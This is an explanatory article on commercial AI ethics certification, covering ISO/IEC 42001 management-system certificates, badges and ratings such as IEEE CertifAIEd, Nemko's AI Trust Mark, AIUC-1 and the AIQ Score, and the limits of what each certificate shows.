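# Commercial AI ethics certification and its credibility

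## What a certificate says and who stands behind it

AI ethics certification means assessing an AI system, the organisation that builds or runs it, or a person who works on it against stated ethical criteria, and recording a favourable result in writing. Companies pay for these assessments so they can show customers a certificate, a badge or seal (in the trade, a "mark"), or sometimes a score. Standards bodies, governments, professional associations and private firms have all written such criteria. Most of the certification system comes from older fields such as electrical safety and factory quality control.

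Demand for certification arises because buyers cannot see how an AI system was developed. A hospital choosing software to rank patients by urgency can watch a demonstration and read the brochure, but it has no easy way to learn where the developer got its training data, which tests it ran, or what happened when a test failed. Every vendor will claim to have been careful, and a careless vendor can make that claim as easily as a careful one. A vendor that did the work therefore wants a signal that its rivals cannot copy without effort.

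### The information gap

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) develops this argument for AI, drawing on management research about certification in other industries. Because insiders know more than outsiders, a buyer has trouble picking a good supplier and then checking that the supplier keeps to what it agreed. An outsider can detect a "credence" attribute, such as bias against one group of patients, only as a pattern over many cases, and a single customer rarely has many cases. Outsiders cannot detect "Potemkin" attributes at all, such as whether the developer tested the system rigorously before release or kept to its own ethical principles while building it. A certifier can help with both kinds of attribute because it can pool observations and ask for inside access. Certification also gives a company a motive to meet the criteria, since it gets public credit for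 meeting them and risks exposure for missing them.

All this holds only if the certificate is accurate and the criteria are good, and Cihon and colleagues describe how each condition can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", a company adopts an ethics policy and wins the mark, but its engineers carry on as before. In "means-ends decoupling", everybody follows the criteria, but the programme still misses its goal because the criteria were wrong. One of their examples is a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it does well on demographic diversity. Once better datasets appear, the rule holds systems back. A stricter auditor can catch a company that ignores its own policy, but can't find a badly chosen criterion just by auditing, because the audit measures the company against that criterion.

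Cihon and colleagues cite some evidence from an older programme, ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. In the studies they cite, certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and part of the effect may lie in which companies apply, since firms with higher revenues tend to adopt certification more substantively. Cihon and colleagues had much less evidence on AI, drawing on seven programmes and proposals, public documents and three interviews. Their ratings are judgements and are not entirely consistent. They rate how closely a certification mark would match actual practice when a third party certifies AI systems as "medium" in their discussion but "high" in their summary table. For companies that certify their own systems, they give "low" in both places.

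### First, second and third parties

The trade takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In a first-party assessment, the provider examines itself. If it then states in writing that it meets the requirements, that statement is a declaration, or self-declaration. An assessment by a consultant working on the provider's behalf and under its control is also first-party. A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest as a user, such as a customer auditing its supplier, a government purchasing office or a consumer association. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Only a third party's statement counts as certification in this vocabulary, although Cihon and colleagues also call a declaration "self-certification".

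Independence here means freedom from the provider's control or authority. The definition doesn't cover who pays, so a certifier that depends on its applicants' fees can still be a third party.

The vocabulary does not rank the three kinds of assessment either. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards* (2021), a guide for the committees that draft standards, bases the choice between them on the level of risk, what customers and regulators require, and how much independence the situation calls for. A large buyer may well learn more from its own audit than from somebody else's certificate, because it chooses the questions. A small buyer cannot send auditors to every vendor, so it relies on the certificate instead. According to ISO/IEC, however, a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee.

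### A person, a management system or a product

A certificate for an individual records that they took a course or passed a test. Elements of AI, a civic education course from the University of Helsinki and the consultancy Reaktor, gives one to anyone who completes at least 90% of the exercises and scores at least 50% on those attempted. Cihon and colleagues considered certificates for individuals weak evidence about AI ethics, because technical knowledge in the field dates quickly and there is no ready test for moral character.

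A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems. Its certificates are easy to misread because, as ISO explains, they apply to the management system "and not the organization or its products and services themselves".

In product certification, the certifier assesses the product itself. Underwriters Laboratories does this for electrical and fire safety, and a few programmes have tried to do it for AI systems.

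The hospital in the example above wants to know whether the software ranks patients fairly. A management-system certificate covers whether the vendor has a working procedure for investigating unfair rankings and acting on them. In *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a page for prospective clients, the certifier ERM CVS writes that certification "does not guarantee specific AI performance outcomes". According to ERM CVS, certification demonstrates that the company actively assesses and controls AI risks, including bias, and has a process for responding when the AI's behaviour goes out of bounds. That is useful to a hospital, but it does not establish whether the software ranks patients fairly.

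### One certificate, link by link

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification (Anthropic, 2025). Several parties stand behind that announcement, and each promises something different.

The criteria come from ISO and IEC. A scheme owner develops and maintains a certification programme but need not run it. ISO fills that role only in part. It publishes the requirements but, according to its web page *Conformity assessment*, provides no certification. Its name is the best known on the certificate, but it has made no promise about the certified company. ISO asks people with complaints about a certificate to take them to the certification body. If that fails, ISO will help the parties talk, but it does not guarantee a resolution or assume any liability.

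That promise comes from the certification body, Schellman. It means that Schellman audited Anthropic's AI management system and found that it conformed to the standard within a stated scope. The scope determines which customers can rely on a certificate. When Amazon Web Services announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it covered only Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, so customers of other Amazon services could not have relied on it. A year later, AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit, the periodic check required to keep a certificate valid.

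The wording of a certificate can be narrower still. The Danish company Auditdata (2026) has published a certificate that covers its use of AI to support software development, operation and the improvement of products, and its use in consulting and internal processes. The certificate lists the last on-site audit as 2 April 2026, the decision as 9 April, and the deadline for the first surveillance audit as 9 April 2027. It is not a verdict on any of Auditdata's products, since it includes the sentence "This certificate does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services."

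Schellman's own accreditation comes from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an accreditation body in the United States. Accreditation is a formal statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities. ANAB therefore vouches for Schellman, not for Anthropic or Claude, and only for the standards named in the accreditation. For example, ANAB has accredited the audit firm Linford & Company for ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, but the firm's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* warns that no certificate it issued for the AI standard would be accredited. Two certificates to the same standard may therefore not both be accredited.

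Buyers get the company's own account of the certification. Anthropic told customers that it independently validates "a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and that it "underscores our commitment to AI safety". The claim about the framework is fairly close to what an auditor of a management system examines. The claim about commitment is Anthropic's own interpretation, which an audit of processes can support only indirectly. Anthropic also named the certifier and the accreditor and put the certificate on its website, so customers can look up its exact scope.

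### Why ethics is harder to certify than electrical safety

Nearly everyone agrees that a kettle should not electrocute its owner or start a fire. It boils water in a hospital much as it does in a school, and the kettle in the shop is the same as the one the laboratory tested. An AI system can differ from a kettle in all three respects.

Certification depends on agreed criteria, which AI lacks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reports two years of discussion in a working group of academics, auditors and companies. The group found that early management-system and governance standards for AI either deliberately leave the core meaning of "responsible" open or define it in detail in ways that may not fit what governments and societies want. It asked whether the standards are meant to deliver safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit, and concluded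 that governments, rather than a standards committee, must set the objectives before certifiers can know what to look for. The Responsible AI Institute, which sells AI badges, helped convene the group. It therefore has an obvious interest in the group's call for government support of the market, which makes the admission that objectives are missing more telling.

Harm also depends on use. The same face-matching software can unlock its owner's phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, where an error can put the wrong person in jail instead of just annoying the owner. A certifier can certify a system for one use only, as Malta did. This makes the certificate more meaningful, but a general-purpose system would need a separate certificate for each use.

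Developers retrain models, add data and push updates after a system is certified, and each change may mean the assessment no longer describes the system. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) limited a certificate to two years and required the holder to seek approval for some material changes and give notice of others. Cihon and colleagues instead recommend relying on criteria that go out of date slowly, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical criteria as methods improve. They also had a practical reason for this, because in 2021 the methods for verifying fairness, explainability and safety were still under development, while those for checking documentation were further along.

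Much of the appeal of management-system certificates is that a process can stay the same while the models it governs change, and an auditor can check it without first settling what fairness means. The drawback is that the further the criteria are from the system's behaviour, the less the people affected by the system can learn from the certificate.

### Early programmes

The first national and professional programmes took shape slowly between 2018 and 2020. In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a voluntary "Turing Certificate", modelled on the Fairtrade label on coffee, so that consumers would not "need expert knowledge to make ethical choices", as CEDA's *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI* reports. The Transport Workers Union called the idea "miles off", according to iTnews' *Chief Scientist's 'Turing stamp' for AI blasted*, and wanted direct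 regulation instead. Three years later nobody had enacted Finkel's proposal. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, launched an ethics certification programme in October 2018 and by February 2020 had finished a first phase of work on criteria for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. Malta went furthest, with its Digital Innovation Authority announcing in 2019 what it called the world's first national AI certification programme. Applicants were to engage an auditor from an official register and, in most cases, build in a "harness" to contain specified failures and a logging device kept on Maltese territory. The programme opened in summer 2020, but had not received a single application when Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021. OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in a database of national policies, lists it as inactive. The Authority now issues a more modest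 *Mark of Credit* (2026), which it gave to Malta's environment ministry for a pilot of AI in utilities. The mark lasts a year and recognises that the ministry completed a supervised trial covering, among other things, alignment with Malta's ethical AI framework. It is expressly not a licence or regulatory approval.

Doteveryone, a British charity that worked on responsible technology, planned a trust mark for consumers but gave up on it. *A trustworthy tech mark* sets out the plan, which avoided a checklist of features because one written for a thermostat would not suit a connected car, and either would soon be out of date. Any company could display the mark if it filed evidence in a public online repository under ten headings of responsible practice. Anyone could read, reuse or challenge that evidence, and this public scrutiny would replace a formal certification body, at least at first.

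The charity tried the idea on seven start-ups with a social purpose, over eight weeks, in ten exercises averaging twelve questions each. Doteveryone's *Exploring a Trustworthy Tech System* (2018) reports that four of the seven changed something or planned to and that, according to 70% of responses, the information would accurately show a company's trustworthiness. But the reviewers of an insurance app had no information on how it decided whom to cover and at what price, and they wrote that finding unintended bias there would need a different type of audit. Two other companies had outsourced their software, so contractors outside the exercise held much of the answer.

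*Why we haven't made a trustmark for technology* (James, 2019) explains Doteveryone's decision to stop after its pilot. The short explanation is that digital products "aren't like bananas". Small firms found providing evidence the hardest part, because it touched on commercial secrets and took time they did not have. A real mark would have needed years of investment and a strong enforcement body. Doteveryone also doubted that shoppers would benefit, and saw little sign that public worry about technology was affecting purchases. Even companies that already took ethics seriously had found the questions useful, so the charity turned them into tools for use inside firms. Seven willing start-ups are limited evidence about trustmarks in general, and James did not rule out creating one later. The pilot did show that a company can benefit from answering hard questions without the process giving outsiders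 a reliable signal.

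## The badges, scores and certificates on sale

At the end of 2026, a company that wants to show customers proof of responsible AI can pay $349 for a reviewed questionnaire or open its records to an assessor for up to three months. Either way, it gets a badge for its website. The offers differ mostly in what the seller does before issuing the badge. Some sellers only read answers and documents, while a few test the AI itself.

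The badges, scores and certificates look more alike in brochures than they are, because nearly every seller describes its criteria as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, the European Union's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anyone can write a questionnaire that draws on those documents, so alignment doesn't mean that an auditor has checked a company against any of them. ECI, one of the cheapest sellers, tells applicants this about its own badge.

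### Questionnaires

ECI is a membership body that also runs a course in AI governance. Its AI Governance Essentials badge costs $349 a year, or nothing extra for members, and covers an organisation rather than a particular AI product. The applicant works through fourteen controls, such as naming an accountable executive, keeping an inventory of AI tools and planning for incidents. Five apply only if the organisation has high-risk uses or uses AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence. An executive signs a declaration that the record is accurate, an ECI employee reviews it, and the organisation receives a bronze, silver or gold badge for twelve months.

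A fee of $349 can pay for someone to read a set of documents, but not for much testing. The application form has an option for applicants who have evidence but can't upload it. Even a gold badge holder may still have controls that need "targeted improvement", possibly including its review of bias. Applicants get a report listing what to fix and can resubmit during the year without paying again.

ECI also markets the assessment to organisations that would rely on it, such as large companies, private equity funds and insurers. They can invite their suppliers or applicants to take it, and each invited organisation pays the $349 fee itself. The inviter sees the badge level but not the evidence or the detailed report, unless the invited organisation shares them. One of the fourteen controls covers how an organisation checks its suppliers' use of AI. A supplier's badge counts as evidence for this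 control, so a company can meet part of its own assessment by getting its suppliers to buy the same assessment.

A smaller scheme, CAGA's *Certified AI Governance Assessment*, doesn't require documents. It offers agencies, consultants and other businesses a score from 0 to 100, a certificate and, for those that qualify, platinum, gold or silver status. CAGA collects its information through an online form with sixteen multiple-choice questions on data, transparency, human oversight and risk, plus some background about the business. One question asks whether the business passes off AI output as its own original work, and the answers run from "Never" to "This is our standard practice". The form has nowhere to upload evidence. It also has an error in its options for business size, which leave out a business with thirty staff.

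A third party issues this certificate but relies entirely on information from the applicant, which makes the certificate very close to a self-declaration. CAGA gives no price or expiry date. Anyone can look up a company's status by name or report number. On its website, CAGA also invites the public to report businesses for misleading claims or irresponsible use of data. It treats the reports as allegations until it has reviewed them, and may then publish them under the company's name. It says that a reported company may respond or "pursue official CAGA verification".

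### Badges from a membership body

The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, sells verification through membership. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* names IBM, KPMG and Mastercard as part of the institute's community and describes three membership tiers. Standard Enterprise members get governance frameworks, forums and a basic readiness assessment. Large Enterprise members also get verification of up to two AI agents through a programme called TrustX. Strategic Partners can have a whole portfolio of agents verified, may chair and sponsor industry working groups, and receive "personalized market visibility". The list gives no prices.

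The Responsible AI Institute has two programmes. TrustX assesses individual agents and systems, and RAISE Pathways certifies how an organisation governs AI. RAISE Pathways has four levels: Foundation, Advanced, Domain-Specific for regulated industries, and Executive for leaders. According to the institute's *Verification Badges*, a successful organisation appears in a public registry and may use its badge in marketing and contract bids. The certification agreement sets how long the badge lasts, so different badges may run for different periods. The institute can revoke a badge, but first gives the holder a chance to fix the problem.

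It is harder to tell who makes the decision. Neither *Verification Badges* nor the FAQ names the verifier. *Verification Badges* includes independent verification as a step towards RAISE certification, while the FAQ's five steps go straight from training to "verified credentials".

The Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* describes TrustX, which offers a score, a badge, a file of evidence for auditors and anonymised comparisons with other systems. A healthcare version is available and one for financial services is "coming soon". The institute claims that regulators recognise the badge but does not name any that do. In November 2026 the Responsible AI Institute (2026) added a TrustX Assurance Lab for testing the controls on autonomous AI, which it describes as independent and vendor-neutral. The institute offers TrustX only to its paying members, which makes its claim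 of independence from AI vendors somewhat harder to defend.

### Marks that follow an assessment

IEEE sells CertifAIEd, a certification mark for individual AI systems. Experts authorised by IEEE work with the developer's team to decide which ethical risks matter for the system, then assess it against the relevant criteria. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE describes the price as "size and scope dependent". A public register lists certified products, and IEEE says the City of Vienna was the first city to earn the mark.

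A cheaper logo reads "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". An individual assessor who has passed IEEE's courses pays $999 a year for a licence, reviews a company's product and submits the result. The company then pays $499 a year to be listed in a register of assessed products. IEEE warns that this "basic review" does not meet the requirements for certification, but also tells companies that it proves their "dedication to ethical AI". Upgrading to full certification costs a one-off $2,999, less the listing fee. Few customers who see the logo will know that "assessed" and "certified" mean different things here.

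TrustArc, which sells privacy compliance services, certifies that a company has built data protection into its AI products, services or operations. Its staff look for gaps, suggest how to close them and award a seal and a letter of attestation, with a review each year. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* gives no price. It advertises more than 10,000 certifications, but that figure is for the company's TRUSTe seals in general.

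The Norwegian testing company Nemko offers an AI Trust Mark for products that contain AI. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* presents it as confirmation that a product complies with regulations and ethical practices. Assessors mostly examine how the company developed the product, under seven headings that include risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. Nemko Digital states openly that they do not test the model for bias, accuracy or explainability, although it is considering adding tests. A hospital could therefore buy patient-ranking software with this mark and still not know how often it ranks patients wrongly. The assessment takes four to twelve weeks, depending on risk, and the mark lasts two years with an annual check.

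Other sellers do test models. *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026), from the British standards and certification company BSI, announced a mark for a company whose AI model and use of data had passed independent tests. BSI says the result demonstrates that the models and datasets "are performing as reported". This is direct evidence about a system, but the tests compare the system with what the company reported about it, so a modest but accurate claim could pass. In Austria, Know Center (2026) has introduced its own seal for AI tools, services, systems and models.

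The media industry has a separate scheme, run by the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a non-profit that audits publishers for advertisers. AAM certifies how companies govern and disclose their use of AI. Its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* covers eight areas, and some of its requirements are unusually concrete. Publishers must label an article generated entirely from prompts, or a synthetic voice speaking words that a real person never said, and the auditors look at a sample of the content. Only organisations that train or modify models must look for bias. If the auditors find gaps, they advise the applicant on how to close them before certification. AAM publicly lists only the organisations that pass, and reviews them every year.

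In April 2026 the Alliance for Audited Media made its Ethical AI Certification a membership benefit for all publishers (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026). In September the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* became the first publisher to earn it (Alliance for Audited Media, *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification*, 2026). Integral Ad Science, an advertising measurement company, had already become the first company of any kind to hold it, and MediaNews4U reported that its audit extended to products. In October 2026 ABC UK, Britain's media auditor, announced a partnership with the Alliance on the certification (ABC UK, *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*).

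### Ratings

A rating can show that one company did worse than another, while a certificate shows only which companies passed. In April 2026, AIQA Global of Chicago launched the AIQ Score, which rates companies from 0 to 200 on how well they govern their AI. Shashoua (2026), in *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability*, writes that the founders, James Malackowski and his son Chase, modeled the score on IQ tests and credit ratings. James Malackowski had previously helped create a rating system for patents. Vedder was the first law firm to sign up, partly for the guidance and partly, he said, to show clients that it governs AI well.

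AIQA Global (2026) aims the score at investors, insurers and company boards, and calls itself the first independent firm to rate AI governance. That claim is doubtful, because Boston Global Forum (2026) had announced its AIWS Trust Rating for governments, health systems and companies in February, and UKTN (2025) had reported on AI Score, a British start-up that measures companies' AI governance. In its small print, AIQA gives no assurance about "future performance, risk outcomes, or insurance eligibility", which limits the score's use to insurers and investors.

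A company that commissions a rating and dislikes the result has little reason to advertise it. The firm Chase Malackowski hopes eventually to publish "shadow" ratings of every listed company, based on what each has disclosed. Investors could compare companies that never asked for a score, though those that disclose little would be hard to rate fairly. The firm is also developing a share index of companies chosen for the quality of their AI governance.

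In November 2026, PR Newswire's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) announced an AIQA Certified Product Seal, which extended the certification to products. The title resembles Cihon and colleagues' argument about hidden attributes. Some of the demand comes from a firm with ties to the certifier. Ocean Tomo, which James Malackowski co-founded, recommends standardised measures such as the AIQ Score to company boards and compares them with the internal controls that US law requires for financial reporting.

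### A standard with insurance attached

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that answer customers, make bookings or carry out other tasks for a company. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. AIUC owns the scheme, issues the certificates and sells insurance that a certificate can help a company qualify for. Separate audit firms, such as Schellman, collect the evidence and write the reports.

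The certificate covers a company's agents as well as its policies. LRQA, another assessment firm that works with the standard, describes an audit of policies, controls and technical safeguards that includes thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The audit covers failures such as jailbreaks, in which a user gets the system to ignore its restrictions, and prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over the agent. Quarterly testing can catch changes that an annual audit would miss.

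In Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist explained the reasoning for tying a standard to insurance. An insurer tracks where things go wrong and can require customers to take precautions before it covers them. Unlike most certifiers, it also loses money when it misjudges a risk. The best-known example so far is the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports the company's statement that certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover. An insurer's willingness to write a policy is stronger evidence than a badge, but how much stronger depends on the policy's limits and exclusions.

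Other early adopters include the software companies UiPath and Intercom. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises AIUC-1 holders in its STAR Registry, a public list that buyers of cloud services already use to look up providers' security assessments.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

The biggest AI companies have mostly chosen the management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS and Anthropic all hold certificates. Smaller companies have followed. The cryptocurrency exchange KuCoin announced its certificate in August 2026 under a headline about "trusted AI", adding it to four existing certifications in security, privacy and business continuity. Seeq (2026), which makes AI software for industry, announced its own on 3 December. Fernández Peñalver (2026), writing for Nemko in *The AI Trust Mark*, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the leading international standard for AI governance.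 Nemko uses the standard in its own mark, but the list of certificate holders supports her claim.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which BSI (2026) arranges as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. The vendor of the hospital's software would go through them roughly as follows:

- **Plan (clauses 4 to 6).** The vendor decides which systems and activities its management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The vendor then sets objectives, assesses its risks and considers how its systems could affect patients and other people.
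- **Do (clauses 7 and 8).** It provides trained staff, money and documentation, and puts its plans for dealing with the risks into practice.
- **Check (clause 9).** It monitors the results and audits itself, and managers review what comes out.
- **Act (clause 10).** It corrects failures, deals with their causes and improves the system.

An annex lists controls, including assessing the impact of AI systems, recording where data came from, preparing data for training and monitoring systems in operation. The company compares its own measures with this list and has to justify leaving a control out.

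The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum level of fairness. The vendor chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it has them, applies them and responds when they aren't met. Two vendors could both hold valid certificates while one tolerated twice as many wrong rankings as the other. The standard still requires both to decide how many they would accept and to record the decision, so a hospital can ask each vendor for that record.

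Certificates normally last three years, with surveillance audits in between. Certification bodies quote each client a separate price because the work depends on the scope.

### Credentials for individuals

Individuals can buy certification too. The CertifAIEd professional credential lasts three years and requires at least a year's experience of using AI at work, a course and an exam. IEEE members pay $1,198, made up of $699 for the self-study course and $499 for the exam and certificate. Non-members pay $1,448. Training partners set their own prices for live online courses. Retaking the exam costs $299.

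IEEE's certificate for individuals shows that someone has learned IEEE's method, not that their employer follows it. It is also the first step towards becoming an assessor. Assessors pay $999 a year for a licence, and IEEE earns fees from training them, licensing them and listing the products they assess.

### Comparing the offers

The table sets the main offers side by side. A dash marks a detail that the seller's own description leaves out.

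| Offer | What it covers | Who decides | Published price | How long it lasts | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Essentials | An organisation's AI governance | Staff at ECI | $349 a year | 12 months | Verification record |
| CAGA | A business's answers about its AI use | CAGA | – | – | Lookup by name or report number |
| RAISE Pathways | An organisation's governance programme | Responsible AI Institute | – | Set by agreement | Yes |
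| TrustX | Individual AI agents and systems | Responsible AI Institute | Included in the two higher membership tiers, no fee given | Renewal cycle, length not given | – |
| CertifAIEd product mark | An AI system | IEEE and its authorised experts | Depends on size and scope | – | Yes |
| "Assessed with" CertifAIEd | An AI system, basic review only | Assessor licensed by IEEE | $499 a year for listing | Annual listing | Yes |
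| Responsible AI Certification | AI in products, services or operations | TrustArc | – | Annual review | – |
| AI Trust Mark | Mainly how a company develops an AI product | Nemko Digital | – | Two years | – |
| AAM Ethical AI Certification | A media company's AI governance and disclosure | Alliance for Audited Media | Included in publisher membership | Annual review | Yes |
| AIQ Score | A company's AI governance | AIQA Global | – | Describes one point in time | – |
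| AIUC-1 | AI agents and the controls around them | AIUC, using audit firms' reports | – | Tests every quarter | STAR Registry |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system | Independent certification body | Quoted per client | Usually three years | Depends on the certification body |
| CertifAIEd professional | A person's knowledge | IEEE | $1,198 to $1,448 with self-study | Three years | Yes, by name |

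The cheapest offers also have the clearest prices. A small business can find the price of a questionnaire in a minute, but it has to talk to a salesperson to learn the price of most assessed marks.

The sellers don't publish enough information to show how large this market is. ECI, CAGA, the Responsible AI Institute, Nemko and AIQA give no totals for AI certificates on the pages where they sell them. Many different certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and companies announce theirs in separate press releases. IEEE's professional register lists just under 200 people, and IEEE has separately counted 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, but neither number is a count of certified products. Several marks may have been awarded very few times, since AAM certified its first publisher only in September and Nemko has publicised the first award of its mark, in South Korea.

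The Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal’ Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* reported one of the larger figures, 325 applications (not awards) by May 2025 for a government seal that is free to apply for. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, applicants answer questions such as whether they develop AI software or sell AI products, and successful companies display the seal as evidence of their AI capabilities. A company could have such capabilities without being especially ethical.

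### Why companies buy them

Sellers mainly argue that certification helps companies win business. IEEE's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* argues that independent certification builds credibility with customers and investors, and that certified companies get through sales negotiations faster as buyers start writing AI requirements into their contracts. Certification also appeals to vendors that answer a different questionnaire for every customer, because they could answer one and send everyone the result, which saves customers work too.

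The Cloud Security Alliance argues that certification helps buyers. Its chief executive, Jim Reavis, said that organisations now rely on AI agents to make decisions and handle sensitive data, and need a clear way to find providers that have shown they develop and control those agents responsibly. Cihon and colleagues, who were not selling a certificate, also favoured certification, provided the programme is well designed.

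Certification can also help a company before any customer sees the badge. TrustArc, AAM and ECI all tell applicants what is missing and how to fix it. IEEE notes that smaller firms often lack the ethics expertise that large ones can hire, so an outside assessor may be the first person to ask them difficult questions. Mike Blinder, the publisher of *Editor & Publisher*, gave a motive that does not depend on readers recognising the seal. He said the magazine wanted to go through the review it was encouraging other publishers to consider.

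The argument that certification simplifies matters is weaker now that there are more sellers. John Bautista, a partner at Orrick who helped create AIUC-1, told Fortune that companies need "one clear standard that pulls it all together". ECI also describes its fourteen controls as "one independent standard" for governing AI. A supplier whose customers ask for different standards will have to pay for both and still fill in questionnaires.

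## How an assessment becomes a mark or a score

IEEE and AIQA Global have both described how they get from an application to a result. CertifAIEd gives a pass or a fail, and the AIQ Score is a number. Both results depend heavily on decisions that customers can't see from the badge, such as which criteria applied and whether a strong result in one area could make up for a weak one in another.

### IEEE's four steps

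IEEE tells applicants that the process begins with an enquiry, in which an authorised assessor meets the company to discuss its goals, budget and timetable, and they agree which product to assess. In the second step, ethical profiling, the two work out which human values the product could affect and how seriously. This profile determines which of IEEE's four sets of criteria apply. The applicant therefore has a say in how strictly IEEE will examine the product, though the applicant also knows the product best.

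The applicant does most of the work in the third step, assessment. The assessor supplies and explains the criteria and comments on the evidence, but the applicant collects that evidence and writes a "Case for Ethics", a document arguing that its product meets each criterion. In the last step, an IEEE-authorised certifier independently reviews the Case for Ethics and writes a report. If the product passes, the certifier issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to the registry.

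The pilot behind the City of Vienna's mark shows how this works. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the city-owned utility group Wiener Stadtwerke, described it on IEEE's website. The product assessed was software that sorts customer emails for the group's energy supplier, which gets more than 1,000 a day. The software puts each email into one of about 15 categories so that it reaches the right team. A person still reads every email and decides what to do about it.

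Five IEEE experts heard a detailed explanation of the system, then rated how likely it was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged the overall risk to be low and therefore chose only 43 of the accountability criteria, ranging from error analysis to the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference". Wiener Stadtwerke responded with a 150-page Case for Ethics. The experts commented on every criterion, including how the company could improve.

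This seems proportionate for software that sorts emails, since a mistake would usually just delay a reply. But IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna had certified "responsible and sustainable AI Ethics implementation", a very broad description of one email sorter that IEEE had assessed only for accountability. Schabus thought the framework was excellent and strict enough to protect the public, though he was writing for the applicant. His article doesn't list the 26 values or the 43 criteria, and a reader considering the framework left a comment asking what they were.

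### One criterion in detail

IEEE has published some of its transparency criteria in the *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, which covers the first of three levels of detail. Volunteer experts wrote the specification, and it is expressly not an IEEE standard. Six of its nine goals support transparency, and the other three deal with obstacles to it, such as the protection of trade secrets.

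Suppose the vendor of the hospital's software adds a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before the software ranks them. One of the nine goals is that users should know when they are dealing with an AI they could mistake for a person. Its three mandatory requirements are that the vendor make sure users know an AI is involved, let them opt out, and let them challenge the AI's decisions "effectively and efficiently".

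The specification also requires the vendor to provide evidence of what it tells users, how it tells them before they start, how they acknowledge or consent to this, how they can opt out (by speaking to a human operator, for example) and how they can challenge a decision. The vendor might submit screenshots of a welcome message, a consent button, a link to a nurse and a complaints form. The assessor then gives a score from 1 to 5. The usual pass mark is 3, but an especially risky or critical element may need a higher score.

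The assessor has to use judgement on all three requirements. The specification's examples of how to inform users include a pop-up box and the terms and conditions, which few patients in pain will read. The link to a nurse is a weak opt-out if the nurse takes two hours to answer. The evidence list includes a mechanism for challenging decisions, but the requirement is that challenges are effective. A strict assessor would ask how many patients had challenged a ranking, how long they waited and how often the vendor changed it. A lenient one could accept the complaints form, and both could use the text to justify their scores. The overall score is an "aggregate" of the results on the requirements, but the specification gives no formula for it.

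IEEE deliberately left this room for interpretation because the same criteria have to work for an email sorter and a medical chatbot, but it is unlikely to have intended all of it. Under concern with liability, for example, one mandatory requirement is the "presence of transparency-related legal cases", while the evidence for meeting it is the absence of such cases.

The specification also doesn't list every requirement the chatbot would have to meet. IEEE sorts systems into low, medium and high impact, with more requirements for each higher category, and any system likely to harm people's health has to meet them all. But every requirement in the published part applies to low-impact systems, so the additional ones for a hospital must be in the more detailed levels.

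### The registry route

For IEEE's "assessed with" logo, a licensed individual submits an assessment to a registry. The methods are the same, but the procedure is shorter. IEEE calls this a "bridge" between an unaudited product and a certified one.

The steps IEEE lists for the registry route don't include a review by a certifier, so the licensed assessor's opinion may be the only one. In full certification, the certifier can question an assessor who was satisfied with the complaints form.

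### How AIQA builds its score

A company that wants an AIQ Score fills in surveys and supplies documents. According to Ocean Tomo, analysts then check the answers by inspecting models, reviewing metadata and examining audit trails. AIQA Global promised at the launch that companies could take part without revealing details of their models or training data to outside evaluators. Analysts could still inspect a model on those terms, for instance by observing its responses to test questions, but neither account describes what the analysts do.

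Shashoua reports that the score uses 250 data points in five groups of fifty. Governance and accountability makes up 30% of the score, technical robustness 25%, strategic alignment 20%, responsible AI and compliance 15%, and adaptability and education 10%. If the data points within each group count equally, one about governance counts three times as much as one about education. Ocean Tomo justifies the highest weight by arguing that governance failures are the main cause of losses from AI. AIQA's launch announcement referred to five dimensions but named only four, leaving out governance and accountability.

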